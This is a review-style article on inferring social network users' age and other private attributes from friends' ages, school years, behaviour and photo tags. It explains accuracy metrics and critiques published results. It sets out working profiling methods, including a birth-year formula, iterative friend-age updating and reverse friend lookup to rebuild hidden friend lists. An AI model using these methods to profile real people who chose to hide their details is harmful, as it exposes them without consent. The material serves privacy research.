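# Inferring users' age and other personal attributes from their photos and tags on social networks

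## What attribute inference is and how its accuracy is measured

Attribute inference means estimating a fact that a person has not stated, such as their age, gender, home town or occupation, from other data. On social networks, people post photos of one another, tag one another in them and mostly make friends with people like themselves, so there can be a good deal of evidence even about a user who states almost nothing.

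Joanna, a hypothetical user with an ordinary account, is a 27-year-old nurse who hides her birth date and rarely posts. Her friends post often and tag her. A photo tag links a photo, or a face in it, to a named account, and the person who adds it is often not the person pictured. Many of her friends show their ages or the year they left school, and the tags show whom she spends her evenings with. People wish her a happy birthday every year, and one of them posted a picture of the cake. Her face appears in dozens of photos, some with a hospital corridor or a street sign in the background. Someone with the whole collection could also put the photos in order and follow her from graduation to her first job to a new flat.

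Gong and Liu (2018), in *Attribute Inference Attacks in Online Social Networks*, define the task formally. The input is a snapshot of a network: the links between users, what users have done there (pages liked, apps reviewed), and the attributes some of them have made public. The goal is to infer the missing attributes of a chosen set of users. They call this an attack whoever carries it out, and the possible attackers they list include criminals, data brokers, advertisers, surveillance agencies and the network's own operator. According to *Inference Attacks* (2024), a survey of the field, attribute inference is older than the other inference attacks that security researchers study because it developed around social networks before machine learning became popular.

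Attribute inference is easily confused with disclosure, data leaks and face recognition. If Joanna types her birth date into a public profile, she has disclosed it, and nobody needs to infer it. A data leak exposes a record that somebody already held, such as a customer file containing her date of birth. Inference needs no such record; it produces a new guess, which may be wrong. Face recognition identifies a person by matching their face against stored faces of known people, whereas facial age estimation estimates a stranger's age without identifying them.

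*Privacy Intelligence* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), a survey of image privacy, sorts the sensitive content of photos along similar lines. Some is observable, such as a face or a number plate. Some is contextual and comes with the image, such as tags, captions and camera metadata. The rest is inferential, and the survey includes facial age here because machines can deduce it while human viewers find it hard to perceive. The classification seems right, since a photo shows wrinkles and a hairline, from which age has to be inferred, but the survey's reason is a little odd because people guess age from faces all the time.

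### Four observers

How much of this evidence is available depends on who is looking, and strangers see the least. *Estimating Age Privacy Leakage in Online Social Networks*, by Dey, Tang and colleagues, reports that strangers on Facebook in 2010 often saw only a person's full name and photo. Of the 1.47 million New York accounts in the study, only 1.5% showed an age to strangers, but about 83% showed a friend list. The UK communications regulator Ofcom (2025) found that among British 3- to 17-year-olds with their own profile, only 16% include a picture of themselves that anyone can see, rising to 21% among teenagers. A stranger can also see whatever Joanna's friends leave public. Gong and Liu point out that a friendship is visible if either person's friend list is public, so hiding her own list does not necessarily hide her friendships.

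A friend typically sees the full profile, including photos and greetings, and can pass them on. In an example from Liu and colleagues, Alice shares holiday pictures with "people who know me". Her partner Bob appears in them but had no say in that setting. David, who belongs to Alice's circle but not Bob's, now knows about a relationship that Bob may have wanted to keep from him.

An app with permission to read the photo library, such as a picture editor or a backup service, has access to photos that the owner never posted. *PAL-Bench* (2026), a test for AI systems, simulates this access by giving the system an album covering 12 to 24 months, from which it has to reconstruct the owner's occupation, city, hobbies and family structure. Having more images naturally helps the attacker, according to *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes* (2025), a study of profiling from groups of photos.

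The platform has the most evidence, because it holds the birth date that Joanna entered and hid, her friend list, every tag whatever its privacy setting, and a log of her activity. More evidence has not guaranteed good estimates, though. In a 2026 report on age checks, Ofcom expressed "serious doubts" about some systems that infer age from a user's activity and behaviour, and thought that some may have missed large numbers of children.

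### Homophily

Much of the evidence is useful only because friends resemble each other, a tendency sociologists call homophily. In *Birds of a Feather*, McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook (2001) state the principle as "similarity breeds connection" and find it in ties of marriage, friendship, work and advice. They report that race and ethnicity divide personal networks most sharply, followed by age, religion, education, occupation and gender, in roughly that order.

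How useful friends are for inferring an attribute depends on how strongly friends tend to share it, and on Facebook this varied enormously between attributes. *The Anatomy of the Facebook Social Graph* (2011), a study of the whole network, found that 84.2% of friendships were within a single country. Gender was almost no help, since women made up 51.8% of women's friends and 51.3% of men's. Age lay between these extremes. A randomly chosen friend was most likely to be exactly the user's own age. The probability fell almost exponentially for older friends, but for younger friends it fell and then levelled out, so older users had a long tail of younger friends. Young users had most of their friends within a few years of their own age, while older users' friends were spread across a wide range of ages. Joanna's friends are therefore a better guide to her age than her grandmother's friends would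 be to her grandmother's.

Gong and Liu describe a second method, which they summarise as "you are how you behave". It compares a user with other people who like the same pages or review the same apps, and infers that the user shares the attributes of the closest matches. It doesn't need data about the user's friends.

### Errors in years

To judge any such estimate, researchers need a number for how wrong it is. Two are standard for age. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the error in years, ignoring its direction:

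MAE = (sum of |estimated age − true age| over all users) ÷ (number of users)

The cumulative score, CS(k), is the share of users whose age the method estimates to within k years. Researchers who estimate age from faces had used both measures before Dey and colleagues applied them to social networks. Here they are for five invented users.

| User | True age | Estimate | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|
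| A | 19 | 21 | 2 |
| B | 23 | 22 | 1 |
| C | 26 | 29 | 3 |
| D | 31 | 27 | 4 |
| E | 58 | 38 | 20 |

The errors add up to 30, so the MAE is 30 ÷ 5 = 6 years. Two of the five errors are at most two years, so CS(2) is 40%. Four are at most four years, so CS(4) is 80%. The MAE doesn't describe any user in the table particularly well, because user E accounts for two thirds of it. Without E, it would be 2.5 years. CS(4), on the other hand, ignores how far an error exceeds four years, so it would stay at 80% whether the estimate for E were 8 or 98. Having both figures is useful, and having them separately for each age group is better still.

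### Why every figure needs a baseline

Whether an MAE of six years is good depends on the baseline, which is the score of a method that has no evidence about the users. The simplest baseline guesses the same age for everyone. Guessing 26 for all five users gives errors of 7, 3, 0, 5 and 32 years, for an MAE of 9.4 years and a CS(4) of 40%. The estimates in the table are clearly better than that.

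Without E, the remaining four people are all young adults, and guessing 25 for each of them gives an MAE of 3.75 years. Someone could advertise this method as "accurate to within four years on average" even though it doesn't use the photos.

Guessing the same age for everyone can work fairly well on a real network if most users are close in age. In a Twitter sample from 2010, the 10,915 users who gave an age in their biographies averaged about 21.7 years old, and 70% were between 15 and 29, according to *Nepotistic Relationships in Twitter and their Impact on Rank Prestige Algorithms* (2010). Guessing 22 every time would have been right to within seven years for about 70% of them. New York's Facebook users varied more in age, and a constant guess did worse there. Dey and colleagues guessed the mean birth year of the users who showed one publicly and got an MAE of 8.52 years; the median gave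 8.91. Either guess came within four years for only about 40% of users. Although the median had the larger MAE, it had the higher cumulative score for any error limit below nine years. Because a baseline's accuracy depends on the ages of the people tested, a method tested on students and another tested on a whole city each need their own baseline.

Predictions of categories also need a baseline for comparison. If 95 of 100 users are adults, a program that always answers "adult" is 95% accurate but finds no children. In *How well can machine learning predict demographics of social media users?*, Cesare, Grant and colleagues (2017) reviewed 91 studies and found that accuracy was the most commonly reported measure, although they warn that it is misleading in this way whenever one group dominates.

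### Where the true ages come from

Measuring accuracy requires ground truth, the attribute values against which researchers check estimates. Users have usually stated these values themselves, in a profile field or a post. *ReportAGE* (2021) describes a program that searches people's tweets for statements of their exact age. The program found an age for 54% of the users in a collection built for pregnancy research, which left no age to check estimates against for the other 46%.

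Some researchers use human judges instead, a method Cesare and colleagues are rightly wary of. In one study they describe, at least two of three paid workers could assign an age range to 96.6% of 1,000 Twitter profile pictures, but nobody compared the ranges with the users' real ages. Agreement among people looking at the same photo is weak evidence that they are right. Annotators also sometimes leave out age group, gender or hair colour even where an AI model can detect them, according to *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026).

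Self-stated ages have two weaknesses. The more obvious one is that people lie. Dey and colleagues excluded every user who claimed a birth year before 1931 because many of those claims were clearly jokes, and they accepted that this would also exclude a few people who really were that old. Smaller lies remained in the data. The researchers argued, plausibly, that adults cannot easily lie about their age in front of family and schoolmates, but they conceded that some minors claim to be over 18.

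Later surveys suggest that many do. In August 2024, 22% of British 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile had a profile age of at least 18, according to Ofcom research quoted by the trade news site Biometric Update. The false age can remain even after the child is old enough to join. For example, a ten-year-old who signs up as 13 will have a profile age of 18 at 15 (Ofcom, 2022).

These are conservative survey estimates. For Ofcom's *Children's Online User Ages Wave 4 Quantitative Research Study*, the polling company YouGov asked children in early 2025 for their real birth date, the birth date they had entered and how long they had had the profile. If a child under 13 had signed up with their real birth date but could not say how long ago, the calculation used an assumed profile age of just 13. Ofcom therefore treats the results as minimum proportions. It has since cancelled the next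 round, *Children's online 'user ages' Wave 5*, because the method is no longer feasible.

In September 2026, YouTube, TikTok, Snapchat and Instagram still relied solely on users' declared ages when they created accounts, according to The Irish Times' *Measures to keep young children from accessing online platforms failing, says CyberSafeKids* (2026). The platforms probably do not know how many of their users are children, the Australian regulator Julie Inman Grant said in a statement carried by Medianet (2025). If a 15-year-old's profile says 18, a method that correctly estimates 15 is three years off when scored against the profile, and a method trained on such profiles learns to reproduce the false ages.

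The other weakness, which is harder to fix, is that people who state their age may differ from people who hide it, whose ages the method is meant to infer. On Twitter, young people revealed their age more readily, according to *Probabilistic Inference of Twitter Users' Age based on What They Follow* (2016). Location data has the same problem. Social media users under 50 are more likely than older ones to tag where they are, according to surveys cited in *Confounds and Consequences in Geotagged Twitter Data* (2015).

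In the New York data, too, users who still showed their birth year to strangers tended to be younger than the users on whom the method had to work. The first group had a median birth year of 1983 and a mean of 1980. On the much larger test set, guessing 1980 for everyone gave a smaller MAE than guessing 1983. Since the constant guess with the smallest MAE for any group is that group's median, the median birth year in the test set must have been earlier than 1983.

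There are partial remedies. The Twitter age study used survey and census data to correct the proportions of young and old in its totals, but this correction can't show whether a 40-year-old who hides her age behaves like one who states it. In July 2009, Facebook's default settings let anyone who joined the New York network read full profiles, and 515,000 of its 1.67 million users gave a birth year. Facebook then changed the defaults, so by the following March Dey and colleagues could test their estimates on people whose ages strangers could no longer see. *PAL-Bench* avoids the difficulty by inventing the owner first and then generating the photos, so the owner's attributes are known exactly, but the owner is fictional.

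### Scores that do not share a scale

Studies that infer age report the error in years, the share of people placed in the right age band, or a score for how closely the estimates match the true ages. These measures can't be compared directly to decide which study is most accurate, as the example of the five invented users shows.

With three age bands (under 20, 20 to 29, and 30 or over), three of the five estimates land in the right band, for an accuracy of 60%. User A, who is 19 with an estimate of 21, counts as a miss despite an error of only two years, while user E, who is 58 with an estimate of 38, counts as a hit despite an error of twenty. With only two bands, under 18 and adult, the same estimates score 100%. Correlation, a common similarity score, measures how well the estimates rise and fall with the true ages, and reaches 1 for a perfect straight-line match. Here it is about 0.94,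 because the estimates put the young users low and the oldest user highest. A method that overestimated every age by exactly ten years would have a correlation of 1, but an MAE of 10 and a CS(4) of zero.

The same set of guesses can therefore be scored as 6 years, 80%, 60%, 100% or 0.94, depending on the measure. Converting one score into another requires the individual ages and estimates, which studies rarely publish.

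Published methods also tend to score lower when they sort people into more age bands. Cesare and colleagues averaged the F1-score, which combines the share of people placed in a band who belong there with the share of the band's real members that the method found. The average was 0.91 for studies with two age bands, 0.73 with three and 0.71 with four. The few studies that predicted exact ages had an average correlation of 0.73, which is a different measure and can't be compared with the F1-scores.

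Another measure, AUC, is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen member of a group a higher score than a randomly chosen outsider. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. *Your Age Revealed by Facebook Picture Metadata* reports an AUC of 62% using only Facebook's automatic picture descriptions, a modest gain over chance, and 89% when other users' reactions are included. These figures are not the percentage of users whose age was inferred correctly.

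A method can also seem much more accurate than it is if it is allowed to leave cases unanswered. Gong and Liu correctly inferred cities where users had lived for 57% of users, and for over 90% when they kept only the half about whom the method was most confident. *The Pervasive Blind Spot* (2025) tested AI models on personal videos. The best model scored 76.86% for occupation, against 29.88% for human judges, but it answered "unknown" 96.5% of the time, while the humans always gave an answer.

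## Estimating age from the ages of friends

Few of the 1.47 million New York Facebook users showed their age to strangers in March 2010, but 21.6% showed the year they left high school, and most showed a list of their friends. Dey and colleagues used these graduation years and friend lists to estimate the birth years of nearly everyone else. They started with the users they had the best evidence for, then gradually used their existing estimates to estimate the rest.

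They also collected the public profiles of 47.8 million friends of these users, many of them outside New York. They excluded accounts that looked inactive, meaning those with ten or fewer friends and no visible birth year or school year. This left about 1.19 million New Yorkers.

### School years and school classes

The 15,975 users who still showed a birth year needed no estimate, and the researchers simply believed them. Another 215,846 hid their birth year but showed the year they had finished high school. To convert one year into the other, Dey and colleagues took 255,012 users who showed both and fitted a straight line:

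BY = 0.9368 × HSY + 108.2107

The formula BY = 0.9368 × HSY + 108.2107 estimates a person's birth year (BY) from the year they left high school (HSY). For someone who graduated in 2001, it gives 1982.75, or 1983 after rounding, which makes the person about 18 at graduation. The average error was 1.11 years, and 94% of the estimates were within two years of the actual birth year.

The formula works better for young people than for old ones. For someone who graduated from high school in 1970, it gives a birth year of 1953.7, which implies graduation at 16. Most people finish high school between 17 and 19, so the estimated age is probably about two years too young. Joke entries and typing errors among the 255,012 profiles may have caused this, since such errors tend to flatten a fitted line. University graduation years predicted age less accurately because courses vary in length and people take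 time off or drop out.

Many users showed neither year but had plenty of old schoolmates among their friends. For each user, the researchers looked for the most common combination of school and graduation year in the friend list. If at least six friends shared it, the researchers assumed the user was in the same class and applied the formula. This produced age estimates for another 453,596 users, with an average error of 1.86 years. A lower threshold would have covered more users but less accurately.

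By this point, 57.5% of the users had an age estimate, with an average error of 1.5 years. Two thirds of these users had shown neither their birth year nor their school year.

### Passing ages from friend to friend

The remaining 506,341 users had no such cluster of schoolmates. For them, Dey and colleagues repeatedly updated each person's estimated age from the ages of their friends:

x(i+1) = α x(i) + (1 − α) Φ

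Here x(i) is the user's estimated age after round i, and Φ is a single number that summarises the known or estimated ages of the user's friends at that point. The weight α determines how much the previous estimate counts in each round. The researchers set it to 0.6 for users with up to 20 friends of known or estimated age, and to 0.9 for users with more. The estimate for a user with few such friends could therefore change more between rounds as more friends' ages were estimated.

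The best choice for Φ was the 70th percentile, the age that 70% of the friends are younger than. It worked better than the median, presumably because Facebook had so many young users that a typical person had more younger friends than older ones.

Suppose that Joanna, the 27-year-old nurse, has too few schoolmates on the network for the class method. Seven of her friends already have ages: 23, 24, 25, 26, 26, 30 and 41. Five of the seven (71%) are younger than 30, and she has no earlier estimate to average this with, so her first estimate is 30. In the same round, three more of her friends get estimates of 24, 25 and 27 from friends of their own. Joanna now has ten friends with ages, seven of them younger than 27, so Φ is 27 and her next estimate is

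0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 27 = 28.8

Information about people she may never have met reduces the error in her estimated age from 3 years to 1.8. If she had more than 20 friends with known ages, α would be 0.9, and the same two values would give an estimate of 29.7.

After five rounds, about 505,000 more users had an estimated age, and nobody was left to add. The few users whom no chain of friendships reached all got the same guess, a birth year of 1980.

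| Evidence used | Share of users | MAE (years) | CS(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year shown | 1.3% | 0 | 100% |
| School year shown | 18.1% | 1.11 | 96% |
| Most common school class among friends | 38.1% | 1.86 | 91% |
| Repeated updates from friends' ages | 42.5% | 4.48 | 69.3% |
| All of these together | 100% | 2.71 | 83.8% |
| None (constant guess) | | 8.52 to 8.91 | about 40% |

The zero in the top row assumes that everyone who showed a birth year told the truth.

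The overall MAE of 2.71 years is far better than a constant guess, but it averages over two rather different situations. Users whose ages came from the repeated updates made up 41% of the people the researchers could check the method on, but about two thirds of the total error. Having half a dozen classmates as friends revealed much more about a user's age than having friends of roughly the same age.

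Dey and colleagues also tried a more elaborate Φ that combined the mean, median and spread of the friends' ages. They fitted it to the users whose ages they had already worked out, where its average error was 2.10 years. On everyone else the error was 5.13 years, worse than with the plain percentile. People who leave few clues seem to differ from people who leave many, so a method fitted to the easy cases can look more accurate than it is.

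### When the friend list is hidden

All of this requires a list of the user's friends, which about 17% of the New Yorkers hid. If Joanna hides hers, anyone can still rebuild part of it by searching all the public lists for her name, which Dey and colleagues call reverse friend lookup. Zheleva and Getoor had already noted in *To Join or Not to Join* (2009) that hidden friendships could be found this way.

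The rebuilt lists were incomplete because they included only friends who were in the New York data and showed their own lists, but the researchers still recovered at least 15 friends for 46.3% of the users who had hidden their lists.

The researchers were most interested in the 235,377 users who hid their age, their school year and their friend list. They found at least 11 friends by reverse lookup for 128,641 of these users, and applied the class method and the repeated updates to this group. The average error was about 2.8 years, almost the same as for everyone else. They concluded that avoiding such leaks is very hard, even for someone who takes every available measure, and proposed that Facebook hide a friendship on both users' profiles when either one asks.

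I'd be careful with that conclusion.

The other 106,736 users, 45% of those who hid everything, had fewer than 11 recoverable friends and got no estimate, so hiding may have worked quite well for them. The error of 2.8 years also comes from only 16,852 people, all of whom had shown their birth year on the network the summer before.

The people who hid their friend lists were mostly young. By the researchers' age estimates, about 14% of users aged 19 to 30 and 15% of those aged 31 to 40 hid the list, against 2.3% of those over 50. The method works best on young people, so hiding may have seemed to make so little difference partly because the hiders' ages were easier to estimate.

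### Why the estimates fail after 50

The average error was less than a tenth of the user's age for every age below 50, so under five years for a 49-year-old. It then rose steeply, exceeding a quarter of the user's age, or more than 17 years, for users over 70.

Older users gave fewer direct clues to their age, since they less often showed a birth year or school year. They also had fewer friends: on average, a 30-year-old had more than twice as many as a user over 50. Older users' friends were of all ages, and many were presumably their own children, nieces and younger colleagues. Up to about 50, the average age of a user's friends rose almost in step with the user's own age, but after 60 it stopped rising steadily, so 65-year-olds and 75-year-olds were hard to tell apart by their friends' ages.

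Joanna's grandmother, for instance, is 78 and has ten friends on the network, aged 24, 27, 31, 45, 49, 52, 54, 58, 76 and 79. Seven are younger than 58, so the 70th percentile of their ages gives an estimate of 58, twenty years too low. The median would give about 50. More rounds of updating don't help much, because her friends' friends are mostly young as well.

Pokec, the most popular Slovak social network, has the same shortage of older friends. *A novel method for assessing and measuring homophily in networks* (2021) gives the number of mutual friendships within each age band there in 2012. Dividing these counts by the number of members in each band shows that 18- to 24-year-olds had about twelve friends in their own band on average and 40- to 59-year-olds had one, although the older band is almost three times as wide.

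Methods that don't use friends have a similar problem. Nguyen, Gravel and colleagues (2013), in *How Old Do You Think I Am?*, estimated the ages of Twitter users from their language. Both their program and human judges had trouble with older people, because the way people write changes mostly when they are young.

### The same idea on other networks

In his Brazilian master's dissertation, *Percepção de Privacidade em Redes Sociais*, Rauber (2012) adapted the New York method to another set of Facebook users. He recruited participants through acquaintances, emails and fliers, and included their friends, which gave him 59,916 people whose stated birth dates he could check estimates against. His version also used university years and, when nothing else was available, people's tastes. For example, more than 60% of the users who liked the singer Kesha were born around 1988.

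The MAE was 3.52 years, and 79.6% of the estimates were within four years of the true age. Although these figures look similar to the New York result, they are a smaller improvement over a constant guess, because Rauber's users were mostly young. Guessing 23 for all of them gave an MAE of 5.67 years and was within four years for 62.6%. Rauber's method cut that MAE by 38%, whereas the New York method cut the error of a constant guess by 68%.

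One reason for the smaller gain is that Rauber had school information for only 22.5% of his users. For 62% he had to use the median birth year of their friends. This gave an average error of 3.96 years in the first round. In the second round, which covered people whose friends' ages had only been estimated in the first, the error was 6.98 years, and he stopped there to keep the results from getting worse. The error evidently grows quickly when estimates are based on other estimates.

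A method that depends on friends' ages should also do worse when fewer friends state them. In *Exact Age Prediction in Social Networks*, Perozzi and Skiena (2015) measured how much worse. They took 1.14 million Pokec users with an age in their profile, kept between 5% and 95% of the ages, and tried to predict the rest. Friends on Pokec tend to be close in age. According to *Sampling from Social Networks with Attributes* (2017), about 92% of friendships there are between two people on the same side of 31, compared with roughly 69% if people chose friends without regard to age.

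| Method | MAE with 5% of ages known | With 50% known | With 95% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same guess for everyone (the mean) | 7.02 | 7.02 | 7.02 |
| Average of friends' ages | 6.17 | 4.58 | 4.18 |
| Repeated updates | 5.97 | 4.43 | 4.09 |
| Position in the network | 4.15 | 4.15 | 4.13 |

When only 5% of users stated an age, averaging the friends' ages was barely better than guessing the same age for everyone, since most people had few friends with a known age. Repeated updates improved on this only a little. The accuracy of Perozzi and Skiena's own method, in the bottom row, hardly depended on how many ages were known. The method takes many short random walks from friend to friend and records which users appear near each other. It then uses these records to assign each user a position, described by 128 numbers, so that people in the same social circles are close together. It uses the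 ages only in the last step, which fits an ordinary linear regression to predict age from position, and 5% of a million users is plenty for that.

This result is more worrying for privacy than the New York one, because it suggests that nearly everyone could hide their age without much effect on the estimates. But the method needs the friendships of the whole network, which the platform can obtain much more easily than a stranger can. The stated ages were also far from perfect, since about 34% of Pokec members gave no age or an obviously false one, according to *A novel method for assessing and measuring homophily in networks*.

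The same calculations could run on other kinds of links, such as a photo-tag network, which connects people who appear in pictures together.

### Accounts followed on Twitter

On Twitter, people follow accounts that interest them, and those accounts need not follow back. These links are weaker evidence of whom a person went to school with. *What's my age?* (2018) gives the example of a teenager who likes retro music and so is surrounded by much older users.

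*Probabilistic Inference of Twitter Users' Age based on What They Follow* instead treats the accounts a user follows as signs of interests and doesn't require the ages of those accounts' owners. The researchers searched 700 million profile descriptions for stated ages and found them for 133,000 active users, or 0.02%. They then estimated how likely people in each of ten age bands were to follow each of 103,722 popular accounts. For instance, an estimated 0.7% of under-12s followed Walt Disney World's account, compared with 0.2% of 35- to 44-year-olds.

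To estimate a user's age, the method starts with the share of Twitter users in each age band, taken from survey and census data. It multiplies this share by the probability that someone in the band would follow each of the accounts the user follows. The band with the highest result is the estimate. Following eight accounts popular with teenagers is stronger evidence of age than following one video blogger. Unlike methods based on language, this method does not require the user to write anything, which is useful because the median Twitter user in the data had posted only four tweets.

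The method placed 86% of test users in the correct age band (under 18, 18 to 44, or 45 and over), but guessing "45 or over" for everyone would have been right 74% of the time. The share of older users was this high because few older people state their age on Twitter, so the researchers had added about 240,000 users who described themselves as retired or as grandparents. Of the users the method placed in the middle band, only 39% belonged there.

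With all ten age bands, 31% of the estimates were correct, compared with 7% for guesses drawn from the survey data alone. Always answering "65 or over" would have been correct for 49% of this test set, but for only about 4% of Twitter users as a whole, according to the survey data. The accounts a user follows therefore carry information about age, but the method falls well short of giving any particular user's exact age.

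### Location, employer and sexual orientation

Zheleva and Getoor tested how well friends reveal other attributes by hiding half of the profiles on several networks and trying to fill them in. On the photo-sharing site Flickr, guessing the most common country for everyone was right for 27.7% of users. Guessing the most common country among each user's friends was only slightly better, at 28.4%. Only 23.5% of the Flickr friendships in the sample were between people from the same country, whereas Facebook friendships mostly are.

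They did much better, at 56.5%, with a program that used the specific people each user was linked to. Such a program can learn that being friends with a particular person suggests a user is from Mexico, wherever that person is from. Membership of Flickr groups was more informative still, giving the right country for 63.5% of users. Accuracy rose to 83.6% when the researchers kept only the most informative groups and the half of users who belonged to at least one of them. One user claimed to be from all over the world but belonged to a group named after a Mexican magazine.

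Among 1,598 first-year students on Facebook, predicting a student's gender from that of most of their friends was again about as accurate as guessing (50.2% against 50%). A program that used which particular people each student was friends with reached 68.6%, and one that used favourite books, music and films reached 73.4%. For political views, no method was significantly better than guessing the most common answer. Zheleva and Getoor considered this good news for privacy, and it is evidence against the idea that friends reveal everything about a user.

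Gong and Liu combined data on users' friends and behaviour to infer their cities, employers and subjects of study on Google+, which has since closed. Their method gives the target user a fixed number of votes and spreads them step by step through the network to friends, people who reviewed the same apps, films or books, and people with attributes in common. It then passes each person's votes to the cities, employers and subjects they have stated, and picks the value with the most votes for each attribute. Averaged over the three attributes, its top guess was right about 20% more often than that of the best method based on friends alone, and about twice as often as that of the best method based on reviews alone.

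The easiest attribute to infer was where someone had lived. The top guess for country was right for 82% of users, compared with about 64% for the broad category of employer and 55% for the category of subject studied. But Gong and Liu tested only people who had reviewed at least five items. A third of the Google+ users had reviewed anything, and 86% of those had reviewed fewer than five, so the test users were roughly the 5% who reviewed the most. For someone who reviews nothing, the method can use only their friends.

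The best-known example concerns sexual orientation. According to Times Higher Education's *Too much information*, Carter Jernigan and Behram Mistree, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), analysed 4,080 Facebook profiles from the university for a class project. They found that the share of a man's friends who said they were gay helped to predict whether he was gay. DaniWeb, a technology site, reported that 33 of the men in the data described themselves as gay, 21 as bisexual and 1,544 as straight. The students then ran their program on men who had not stated an orientation. They privately knew that ten of these men were gay, and the program classified all ten as gay.

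This is weak evidence of accuracy. The ten men show that the program could find gay men, but not how many straight men it would mislabel. Discover's *Computer Program Can "Out" Gay Facebook Users* noted that the students had no way of checking all of its predictions. When a group is this small, even a low error rate can produce more wrong labels than right ones. If a program found all 33 gay men in the sample but also mislabelled 5% of the straight men, it would name 110 people, 77 of them wrongly. Being labelled gay could seriously harm people, whether or not the label is correct.

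### A more open Facebook

Almost all of these results come from a time when strangers could see far more than they can now, and Facebook had already begun to change before Dey and colleagues published theirs. When members of the same team looked again at 1.4 million New York profiles in June 2011, 53% of users hid their friend list, up from 17% fifteen months earlier, according to NYU-Poly's *Facebook Users Take a Sharp Turn Toward Privacy*. The researchers attributed the rise to press coverage and simpler privacy settings.

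Reverse friend lookup becomes less effective as more people hide their friend lists. If Joanna's friends behaved like the average New Yorker, about 83% of them would have shown a list with her name on it in 2010, but only 47% in 2011. That would still include enough classmates to estimate her age if she had many. The actual share could be lower if people who hide their lists tend to be friends with each other.

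Nobody seems to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 that estimates ages from friends' ages on a current network, so the New York method's accuracy today is unclear. Recent work has mostly moved to inferring attributes from what people write and do. *GraphProfiler* (2026) describes a program that uses a language model to infer age, income, occupation and other attributes from a person's posts, and records which posts led to each answer. It succeeded in 86.7% of cases on SynthPAI, a set of artificial profiles. *From Beats to Breaches* (2026) does something similar with music playlists, which closely resembles inferring attributes from the accounts a person follows.

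Researchers began moving to text before current language models existed. In the studies that Cesare and colleagues reviewed in 2017, predictions of age category from posts alone averaged 76% accuracy, compared with 72% in studies that added profile or network data. The studies used different users and age bands, so this doesn't mean that data about friends made the predictions worse, but it gave researchers little reason to collect friend lists.

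Some researchers now use the platform's own estimates instead. *Feminism, gender identity and polarization in TikTok and Twitter* (2025) compared the ages of two groups of Twitter users this way because the researchers considered any estimate of their own too unreliable. They set up two simulated advertising campaigns, each aimed at people resembling one of the groups, and recorded how many users Twitter estimated it could reach in each age band.

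## What photo tags reveal

Photo tags often show which friends a person spends time with, which a friend list doesn't. When a user posts a photo of a dinner and tags the people at the table, anyone who can see the post learns who was there, roughly when, and who posted it. The user can also tag the restaurant. Darwish and Ghazinour (2020), in *Photos and Tags*, explain that a Facebook tag links to the tagged person's profile if they have an account and otherwise shows only their name in plain text.

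Tagging caught on quickly. Facebook introduced photo albums in October 2005 and emailed people whenever a friend tagged them. Within a month, 85% of users had been tagged in at least one photo, according to Rauber. By 2011, people were adding more than 100 million tags a day.

Rauber argues that a tag is better evidence of a real relationship than a friendship link. Many Facebook users have several hundred friends, while the number of stable relationships a person can maintain is usually put at about 150. People who have never met can exchange messages and comments, but they can hardly appear in a photo together. A friendship link can also outlast the friendship by years, whereas a tagged photo usually gives some idea of when two people were together.

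A tag doesn't always record a meeting. People tag friends in jokes, posters and pictures of food to get their attention, and tags on a group photo from a conference may connect people who never spoke. Facebook lets users place a tag on a particular part of a photo, and Darwish and Ghazinour note that when a photo has more tags than faces, the tags placed away from the faces usually name people who aren't in it. A program that treats every tag as a meeting will count some meetings that never happened. Counting only tags placed on faces would avoid many of these errors.

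### From tags to a network

A photo-tag network links people who tag each other or appear together in tagged photos. The more photos two people share, the stronger their link. Here are four invented photos of Joanna, who is 27:

| Photo | Posted by | People tagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dinner in March | Mia | Joanna, Mia, Tom |
| Hike in May | Tom | Joanna, Tom, Priya |
| Concert in June | Mia | Joanna, Mia, Tom, Priya |
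| Wedding in July | Carol | Joanna, Carol |

Joanna is tagged in three photos with Tom, two each with Mia and Priya, and one with her aunt Carol. If Mia is 26, Priya 27, Tom 28 and Carol 53, counting each person's age once per photo with Joanna gives 26, 26, 27, 27, 28, 28, 28 and 53. The median is 27.5, half a year above Joanna's real age of 27.

Her full friend list also includes six colleagues, relatives and old acquaintances, aged 19, 31, 34, 38, 45 and 61. The median age of all ten friends is 32.5, which is 5.5 years too high. The tags helped because they gave more weight to the people she goes out with, who happen to be about her age.

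Photo tags can also make an age estimate worse. Joanna's 78-year-old grandmother has ten friends on the network, with a median age of about 50. If she only appears in photos from family parties, with relatives aged 24, 27, 31 and 52, the median age of the people tagged with her is 29. The tags accurately show whom she spends time with, but most of those people are her grandchildren.

### How tightly tagged friends are connected

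Rauber measured whether the people a user tags form closer circles than the user's friends in general. He used the clustering coefficient, which is the share of possible pairs among someone's friends who are also friends with each other. For a person with k friends, there are k(k − 1) ÷ 2 possible pairs, so

clustering coefficient = (friendships among the k friends) ÷ (k(k − 1) ÷ 2)

Joanna's ten friends make 45 possible pairs. If five of those pairs are friends, the coefficient is 5 ÷ 45, or about 0.11. The four people tagged with her make six possible pairs. Mia, Tom and Priya are all friends with each other, but none of them is friends with Carol, so three of the six pairs are friends and the coefficient is 0.5.

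The averages in Rauber's study were very close to the figures in this example. Participants had installed his Facebook app, which recorded their friends and the tags in their albums. The average coefficient was 0.10 for all their friends and 0.52 for the friends they had tagged. The first figure was lowered by friends who hid their lists, since some friendships were then invisible. It rose to 0.13 when Rauber used only people with complete information, and earlier studies had found about 0.16, both still far below 0.52. The gap was also large among participants in Brazil, in India and elsewhere.

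Group size may account for part of the difference. Someone who tags five people at one party has probably tagged people who know each other, while a list of 200 friends spans several schools, jobs and cities. But tags are also useful for inference because they pick out small groups from a long list.

A circle can have a high clustering coefficient even if its members differ in age. A family can be as tightly connected as a school class, but only the class is a good guide to someone's age. An inference program would have to tell the two apart, for example by checking whether the ages in the circle are close together.

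### Inferring age and gender from tags

Rauber also worked with Pesce, Las Casas and Almeida on a 2012 experiment that used photo tags to predict private attributes of Facebook users. Tags helped predict some of the attributes they tested but not others. Las Casas later wrote in *Estimating Age and Gender in Instagram Using Face Recognition* (2016) that the tags had uncovered users' age and gender "with good accuracy".

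"Good" is vague without an error in years or a baseline. Good results for gender would still be surprising, because friend lists reveal so little about it. People may be choosier about whom they appear in photos with than about whose friend requests they accept, which would leave more of a pattern in the tags.

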